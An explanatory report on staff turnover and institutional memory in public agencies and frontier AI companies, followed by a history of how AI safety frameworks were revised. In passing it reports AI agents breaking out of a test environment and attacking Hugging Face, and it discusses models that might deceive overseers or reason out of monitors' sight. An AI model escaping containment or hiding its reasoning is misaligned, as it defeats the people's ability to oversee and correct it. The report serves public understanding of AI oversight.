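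Other local schools, which the mayor did not control, showed no effect, so the new party probably did not harm pupils through something that affected the whole town, such as the local economy. Replacing staff may not have done all the damage, since a new mayor may also change how the municipal schools spend their money. The newcomers also owed their jobs to politics, so they may have been worse teachers, apart from being new. In their 2018 slides, the authors noted that a purge could also help by breaking up an entrenched bureaucracy, but any such benefit here was smaller than the harm.

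*Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation. The results apply most directly to places with close elections and many political jobs. An AI institute would resemble these schools much more if a new government replaced its staff than if its researchers resigned for better pay.

### Appointees and career managers in Washington

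A new US president mostly replaces the people at the top. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) examined whether these political appointees run federal programmes worse than career civil servants. The title refers to George Pendleton, whose 1883 act created a civil service that hired on merit.

Lewis used ratings of 614 programmes from George W. Bush's administration. Agency staff and White House budget officials answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. The answers produced a score from 0 to 100, with results counting for half. Programmes under career managers averaged 69.6, compared with 63.5 under Senate-confirmed appointees and 58.7 under other appointees.

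Appointees tended to run more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage. After Lewis adjusted for budget, type of programme and the politics of the period when the programme began, a gap of five to six points remained. That is about the difference between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the ranking.

Career managers had been in their posts for 38 months on average, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees and 17 for other appointees. Seventy-one percent of career managers had worked in the same bureau before running it, compared with 25 percent of Senate-confirmed appointees. Lewis found that earlier work in the bureau added four to five points to a programme's score. Ten more months in post added two to two and a half points, though the benefit of extra time shrank the longer a manager stayed.

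By a rough calculation from these estimates, the difference in time in post between career managers and Senate-confirmed appointees accounts for about two of the nearly six points that separated the two groups, after allowing for the shrinking benefit of longer tenure. The difference in earlier bureau experience accounts for a little over two more. Longer terms alone would have closed only part of the gap, because appointees also started with less knowledge of the bureau.

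Other experience helped little. Appointees had slightly more education and much more private-sector management experience, but neither predicted better scores. Nor did management experience elsewhere in government. People who had worked in Congress or the White House did score higher on whether a programme had a clear purpose and a sensible design, but not on planning, management or results. This is some evidence that an organisation loses something when it replaces an insider with an equally accomplished outsider, although Lewis studied managers, and technical skills may transfer better.

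Programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and careerists. A fixed term is a kind of rotation, but it also protects the head from early removal. Unlike the Army's six-month commands, a term of several years can keep people in place longer than they would otherwise stay. But only 7 percent of the programmes had fixed-term heads, and those programmes may have been unusual in other ways.

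The study's main weakness is its ratings. The administration was grading its own programmes, and those begun under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, so politics may have influenced the scores. Lewis argued that any bias would favour the president's own appointees, which would make the true gap larger. But when he replaced the scores with the administration's verbal grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", he could no longer distinguish the gap from zero after his adjustments. Trouble in a programme might also both lower its score and drive its managers out. His tests gave no sign of this, but he had nothing as close to random assignment as the Brazilian elections.

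Gallo and Lewis, in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, later extended the work to 1,016 programmes and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lowest. Performance seems to depend on who replaces a departing manager as well as on how often managers leave.

### Averages across many organisations

Neither study covers ordinary resignations. Many other studies do, mostly in companies, and several meta-analyses have each combined the results of many such studies into one estimate. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance, which is almost no relationship (−1 would be a perfect negative one).

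The correlation was stronger for managers (−0.08), in midsize organisations (−0.07), and for measures of quality and safety (−0.12). *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) then combined three earlier reviews with newer work. The average correlation across 121 studies was −0.04, but it varied widely between kinds of performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with turnover.

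| Measure of performance | Correlation with turnover | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Financial performance | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Efficiency | −0.11 | 1.2% |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 | 2.3% |
| Service quality | −0.22 | 4.8% |
| Innovation | −0.23 | 5.3% |

AI institutes do not aim at profit, so the lower rows are more relevant to them than the overall average. March's simulation supports the argument that newcomers bring in ideas the organisation lacks, but the result for innovation fits poorly with it. If that were the main effect of turnover, turnover should harm innovation less than it harms other outcomes. These are correlations, though, and inventive people may leave companies that have stopped inventing.

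One reason the overall figure is so small may be that weaker performers are more likely to leave. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987), a meta-analysis of 24 studies covering 7,717 people, found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving. An organisation that loses its weaker staff and hires average replacements can improve. For the same reason, dismissals should do less harm than resignations, since managers choose who goes. Hancock and colleagues report that another of the 2013 reviews, by Park and Shaw, found that turnover's relationship with organisational performance differed significantly in strength across types of turnover.

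No one has yet established an ideal level of turnover, high enough to bring in new people but low enough to keep experience. Hancock and colleagues looked for one using data from 35 studies and concluded that performance may first rise and then fall as turnover increases, but their evidence is thin. The estimate meant to show this curve is 0.004, and its positive sign would normally mean that the harm levels off at high turnover, not that performance rises before it falls.

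The averages also depend on which studies each review included. More than 90 papers appeared in only one of the three reviews from 2013, and just 29 studies of turnover and performance appeared in all three. The 2016 review that followed them found that turnover correlated at 0.35 with other personnel changes, such as transfers and discharges, and interpreted this as a sign that departures are contagious. Contagion could matter to an office losing people in quick succession, but a bad boss or a reorganisation could produce the same pattern without it.

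### Job-hopping in the British civil service

In the British civil service, many of the people who leave a post stay in government. The Institute for Government estimated in *Moving on* (2019) that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Several departments, including the Treasury, lost a quarter of their staff each year, yet only about 9 percent of civil servants left the service altogether, as Johnstone (2019) reported in *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*. The institute blamed an open internal job market combined with a cap on pay. Officials could apply for any job at any time and usually had to change jobs to get a raise.

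The cost of £74 million a year comes to less than £200 for each civil servant. The Institute of Public Administration (2019) thought the indirect costs were higher, but gave examples instead of a figure. It reported that the Treasury's welfare policy team changed almost entirely in three years, and that changes of leadership contributed to the troubles of Universal Credit, a large reform of welfare payments. A scheme to pay farmers had four senior officials in charge within three years, each with their own priorities. It is plausible that turnover did harm in these cases, but nobody compared them with similar projects that kept their leaders.

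The Institute later had to correct its claim that senior officials remain in post for less than two years on average. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the figure was for how long current officials had been in post so far. If every senior official served the same fixed term, the full stay would be twice that, as it was with the tours in Vietnam.

The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* reports that 13.6 percent of civil servants, or 67,880 people, left the service or changed department in the year to March 2022, the highest rate in over a decade. Moves between departments had nearly doubled in a year, to 4.8 percent of the workforce. The total excludes moves within departments, so a policy team could lose all its staff to other teams in the same department without adding to the official rate. The Institute believes these internal moves are far more numerous,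 but the government publishes no data on them.

High turnover was not always a sign of trouble. The health department's rate rose from 14 to 51 percent that year, mainly because 1,300 people transferred elsewhere in government, probably as the department wound down its pandemic work. Keeping them in the department to preserve institutional memory would have been a poor use of public money.

### What a fair study of AI offices would need

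There appears to be no comparable study of a government AI institute or of a safety team at an AI company. Comparing such organisations with one another would not get far, because there are too few of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of size r at the usual 5 percent level of significance, researchers need roughly

n ≈ (2.8/r)²

organisations. For the correlation of 0.12 with quality and safety, that is about 540. Even the correlation of 0.23 with innovation would take about 150, far more than the number of AI institutes in the world.

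A better study would compare many pieces of work inside a few institutes. Researchers could plant known flaws in AI models, ask teams to find them, and record how many each team missed before and after an experienced colleague left. They would need to compare these teams with others that kept their staff and tested the same models in the same months, because a decline might otherwise mean only that the models had become harder to test. They would also need departures unrelated to the team's performance. Fixed-term contracts ending or a government-wide hiring freeze would serve better than resignations after a quarrel with management.

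Researchers could measure a testing team's skill by planting flaws for it to find, but this would reveal little about whether officials elsewhere still trusted the team's advice or remembered why they had adopted a rule. The researchers would also have to follow the people who left, because a study of the institute alone would miss any good they did with their skills after leaving.

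## Departures from AI companies

The best-known figures on turnover at frontier AI companies come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose talent report also advertises its own software, which tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. SignalFire counted how many of each company's hires were still there two years later. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) lists the results, with Anthropic first. Because SignalFire invests in start-ups, it has some reason to favor a finding that a start-up keeps its people better than Google does, but that alone is no reason to think the count is wrong.

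The age of the retention data is a bigger problem. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the hires dated from 2021 to early 2023, so the count ended in early 2025 and covers none of the departures of 2026. Some of the groups of hires were probably also small. If a company hired 100 people, luck could easily move its figure by eight points either way, enough to account for the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When SignalFire released newer data in August 2025, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too young for anyone to assess their retention with confidence.

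Fortune (2026) published more recent figures from the data firm Zeki, which counts how many researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves.

| Company | SignalFire: still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Fortune: hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
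| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The implied yearly loss is one minus the square root of the two-year figure, assuming that people leave at a steady rate. All four losses are below the quarter of its staff that the British Treasury was losing each year, and far below the Army's 100 percent in Vietnam.

Hires per departure is not a retention rate. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the spring of 2023, and it could have fallen to 2 because more people left, because DeepMind hired fewer, or both. But with a growth rate the ratio can be turned into an estimate of departures. If a company makes r hires for each departure and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then that year's departures are

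g/(r − 1)

of the staff it started with. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* puts the growth of research and engineering staff since 2022 at 97 percent a year for OpenAI and 152 percent for Anthropic. That implies yearly departures of about 21 percent at OpenAI (0.97/4.7) and 7 percent at Anthropic (1.52/21). The estimate is rough, because it combines a ratio for 2025 with average growth over several years, but both data sets have OpenAI losing people considerably faster. Anthropic also grew so quickly that, on these numbers, a slightly smaller share of its researchers and engineers would have been there for over a year.

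SignalFire counted all staff and Zeki counted researchers and engineers in general, so neither data set can show whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues. The evidence on safety staff below is anecdotal. Reporters write about a head of safety who resigns but seldom about the researchers who stay, so a long list of exits is a poor guide to how often safety staff leave. It is more useful to follow particular teams and what happened to their work.

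### OpenAI's safety teams

Since 2024 OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on the risks or the purpose of advanced AI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company closed a fourth in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a company co-founder who was central to the effort, left in 2024. Jan Leike, who led the team with him, resigned shortly afterwards and publicly criticised the company. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other parts of the company. The researchers who stayed still had their knowledge, but a problem that may take years needs somebody whose job is to keep working on it, and a researcher who moves to a group about to release a model gets a manager with nearer deadlines.

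OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) lists it as the next team to be disbanded, but doesn't name anyone who took over its work. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in 2026. Its former leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, but had reportedly left by August. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had reportedly left by then too, after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, so a successor would have no colleague to ask how she did the job.

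OpenAI's Safety Systems department kept its name but had three heads in about two years. Lilian Weng left in 2024 to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, announced his own departure in July 2026. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, took over as interim head, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Both successors came from inside the company, which should have softened the loss if Lewis's findings on American federal managers carry over.

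The fate of OpenAI's Preparedness team is in dispute. The company created it in 2023 to assess whether its most advanced models posed catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats or systems acting with more autonomy. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), Aleksander Madry, the team's first head, ran it until mid-2024, when the company moved him to work on AI reasoning. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team. He held the job for about five months, less time than most American officers in Vietnam were meant to hold a command.

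The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. A company spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. As The Next Web pointed out, the two sides largely agree about who does what, but they disagree about whether several leaders who report to the same person are still a team.

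Little expertise seems to have left OpenAI in this reshuffle. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. But the company gave up the single group that could see all the risks together. Someone still has to remember how OpenAI judged the last borderline model and why, and apply the same standard when the next danger is biological instead of digital. After July that was presumably Jain, who also ran the rest of the safety work.

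The new arrangement soon faced a test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. In September it gave Astra that rating, a first for any of its models. OpenAI could still make the kind of decision it had created Preparedness to make, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that breaking up the team disables its function. But this was an easy test of institutional memory, because the framework already existed and the people who knew how to apply it had changed positions only weeks before. A better test would be whether OpenAI can still make such decisions in two years,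 when many of those people will have left.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the wider merger of safety with research in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web criticised the Preparedness decision but added that a central team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed". People who work beside the engineers will hear about odd model behaviour that nobody would put in a report.

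The usual objection to merging the teams, which Tom's Guide makes, is that a separate team can push back against the people who want to release the product. A separate team should also be better at preserving the reasons for old decisions, because those reasons are in one place and somebody is responsible for them, while a merged team should be better at learning about the current model. If release cycles keep getting shorter, OpenAI will need to learn more about current models and will have less time to preserve the reasons for old decisions.

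### Anthropic and Jacob Coxon

The best-known departures from Anthropic over safety are individual resignations that did not follow the closure of a team. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

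Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon, the researcher who quit, called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it rather than fake. Coxon argued that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

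Anthropic lost little institutional memory when Coxon left. He had been there for less than a year and did not work on safety, so his departure left no safety project without a leader. Reporter.gr describes him as one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety. Another, who did work on safety, had left earlier in the year to take up poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

OpenAI has had higher general turnover than Anthropic and more headlines about departures, but it is also older, and neither measure shows whether it loses safety staff at a higher rate. Comparing those rates would require the number of safety staff at each company as well as the number who left.

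### Where the knowledge went

If Coxon and the poet stay away, the field loses whatever they knew about training or safeguarding models, except what they had passed on to colleagues. Other departures that looked final turned out not to be. Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. On 19 October he announced his return, writing that his departure had become "more of a sabbatical", as La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported. He will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace of AI progress and its implications, a different job from his old one at Preparedness. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that Weng is also rejoining OpenAI, to work on AI that helps improve later generations of AI.

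Someone who returns after five months has missed one or two models and still knows whom to contact. Weng has been away much longer, so much of what she knew about OpenAI's models will be out of date, but she may be one of the few people who remember why the company set up its safety work as it did. The safety teams will benefit little from that memory unless they ask her, because her reported job is outside those teams.

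Much of the knowledge that leaves one frontier AI company goes to another. Over the past year, according to Business Report, 25 percent of the researchers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, so at least 60 percent stayed at the frontier. Scandinaro brought his experience at Anthropic to OpenAI, which is the less common direction. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, according to SignalFire's figures in Fortune (2025), and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. SignalFire thought some of this imbalance was to be expected between a fashionable start-up and a company with a large, long-serving staff.

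A flow this lopsided concentrates expertise, though defenders of turnover say that turnover spreads it. Concentration might be fine if one company could make everybody's models safe, but each company tests and guards its own. When a good evaluator moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's next model is tested better and OpenAI's worse, and it is not obvious that testing has improved overall. The argument for turnover is stronger when the person goes to a company with few evaluators, or to a government institute that tests models from several companies.

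Confidentiality agreements limit what a new employer learns from the people it hires. Strict non-compete clauses, which Fortune (2025) mentions, can also do this by barring people from working for a rival for a time. Because AI models are replaced every few months, some of the knowledge these clauses are meant to protect goes out of date during the delay.

### Departures as warnings

Coxon's resignation is the best example for the view that leaving does more good than staying. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, endorsed "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI. Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi credits Coxon with tipping opinion. As a single pretraining researcher, Coxon could hardly have achieved as much by staying.

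It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) traces Altman's promise to the attack and to Anthropic's announcement of a similar programme. Coxon himself was reacting to a report on the attack by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and he resigned days after it came out. METR could write the report because OpenAI had given it limited access and assigned employees to help, including a safety researcher named Tomek Korbak. The most effective resignation of the year therefore depended on employees who had stayed and on outsiders to whom OpenAI had given access.

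Employees can also warn the public without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon and agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI far more capable than humans do what people want. Stanciuc noted that Hubinger was a serving executive. His statement was in some ways more informative than Coxon's, because he is responsible for the work he was describing. But he was responding to a resignation, and might not have made the statement that week without it.

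David Robinson's departure from OpenAI at the beginning of October 2026 caused a larger loss of knowledge. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, including the one on Astra. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that their culture had to change, and he called for safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI responded that it continued to strengthen its safety practices. The essay gave outsiders an account from someone who knew how the company describes its own risks, but the next report will have a new lead author, who will have to learn which engineers to ask about what and which answers to distrust.

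Robinson conceded in his opening lines that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". If the tenth warning gets less attention than the first, but each departure takes about the same amount of experience from a company, then the trade-off between warning the public and keeping experience gets worse as more people leave. Departures may also reduce internal dissent, because when the most worried employees go, those who stay are less worried on average and fewer will object in meetings. At least one person, Madry, has done the opposite, and he says he came back because safety now had to be a central priority.

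### What leaving takes away

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, describes their case, an unusually clear example of a project losing its people.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of what a model is doing. OpenAI used this written reasoning to investigate how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that argued for preserving people's ability to read such reasoning, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni and others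 at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning from people, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, who had written a similar proposal.

After a September news story about Astra's design, OpenAI looked for a leak. Its investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the source and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of them had set messages to disappear. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies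 leaking anything to reporters. The public evidence does not settle who is right.

OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that the industry needs a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, so the idea may well survive. But the company has dismissed three people who had pressed for it internally, two of whom had led the paper that people from four companies had already agreed on. OpenAI's complaint was about the handling of information, not the quality of anyone's research, so the dismissals were not a way of removing weaker staff.

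Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes an open letter in which the three wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are even partly right, outsiders lost three sources and the firings also discouraged people who still had access from talking.

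Everyone who leaves an AI company loses access to its internal work. Robinson can describe how OpenAI prepared its report on Astra, but he will not see the tests of Astra's successor. Within a year his knowledge will be mostly out of date, although what he knows about the company's culture may last longer. Former employees' warnings are therefore most useful soon after they leave, which is also when they are most likely to worry about breaching confidentiality.

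Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle supply current information without anyone resigning. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and told its employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

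thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the most detail on the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules protect trade secrets and guard against gossip, but they make it hardest to use knowledge that staff have never written down, which a company also loses when those staff leave.

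## How AI companies rewrite their safety policies

A company loses unwritten knowledge when people leave, but its public promises stay on its website until it rewrites them. Frontier AI companies make their main promises about catastrophic risk in safety frameworks. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

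A framework consists mostly of conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to filter dangerous requests, limit who is exempt from the filters, and protect the model from theft. Such a promise has four parts: the capability that triggers it, the way the company decides whether a model has that capability, the safeguards, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. A company can weaken the promise by changing any of these. The last matters most, because the others have little effect if the company may proceed without the safeguards. The promises were originally voluntary, but some state laws now require companies to publish a framework.

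### The versions so far

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, including five in less than five months of 2026. An employee who joined in January 2026 would have worked under six versions by the end of July. Most of the revisions were small, so the count makes the policy look less stable than it was. Version 3.2, for instance, mainly gave new powers over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

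Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated from May 2024 to April 2026. The revisions mostly added to it. The first version covered dangerous abilities in autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules. The second added the risk that a model might deceive the people overseeing it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement, partly because it requires better security against insiders and well-funded attackers, but criticises its section on governance as thin.

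OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new version as more focused on the most serious risks and stricter about safeguards. But the new version also dropped OpenAI's promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder notes that overall risk must not increase, though a company can always argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once one is on the market.

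| Framework | Date | Trigger for action | Required action | Who decides | How the company announces changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Adequate safeguards, or no training or deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | New version with changelog and marked-up text |
| Anthropic 3.4 | July 2026 | A model can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and competitors are either far behind or demonstrably careful | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone; match careful competitors | The same two; board and Trust must also approve if the case rests on competitors' risks | New version with changelog, by the day it takes effect |
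| OpenAI, second version | April 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release; for Critical, during development too | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | Posts on its website |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Security and deployment measures for that level | The company's own staff | Dated list of versions and a note added to its 2025 announcement |

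### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level and it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

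The pledge remained in place until 2026, but Anthropic changed the rules around it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, replaced some tests the policy specified, left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and designed one group of tests without the required safety margin. It began tracking missing techniques, but responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

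Anthropic had a good reason for the longer interval, since evaluators on a three-month schedule had been spending time running tests that they could have spent improving them. It also stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the levels of that ability it had originally chosen were dangerous enough. Both changes look like lessons from a year of testing, and they also made the policy easier to comply with.

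The May 2025 revision was smaller but came at a more awkward time, eight days before Anthropic first applied its third level of security, ASL-3, to a model. The revision excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

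By then the policy also had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it warned that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, without the pledge to pause.

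Anthropic's main reason, which it repeats in version 3.4, is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It also said that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid for planning around future models.

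In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a detailed Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and to grade itself against those goals. It kept a duty to delay in two situations. If it has developed a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are controlling the risk, it must control it at least as well as they do.

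However, neither duty applies if two companies are level and neither can tell how careful the other is. Anthropic itself argues that this kind of close race is the dangerous case. Conditional promises can keep every company careful if they all start that way, but they also allow them all to carry on if none is careful. The old pledge would have bound Anthropic whether or not others were careful, however much it lost by pausing alone.

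Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy in a list of reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports Calvin's objection that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's separate framework supplementing the policy has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei replied with his own list, including a delay to the company's Mythos model, aggressive filtering of biological information and support for export controls. thezvi agreed that these decisions were sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced some of them. Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but Calvin's objection was that the policy no longer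 requires them.

### What happened when the threshold arrived

Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that a year brings as much as two years did before. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows 9 times (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81 times (9²) in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

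The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress might stay steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown caused by something else. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because there would be no strong reason to expect progress to accelerate further. The decision is defensible, but it made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was getting close to it.

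Anthropic crossed the threshold anyway. In early November, METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In an assessment dated 9 November, it had concluded that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The duties to delay depend on what a particular model can do, so they may not apply yet.

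If the pledge had still been in force, Anthropic would soon have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop. Nobody can say whether the safeguards would have passed. But on 30 November it announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models.

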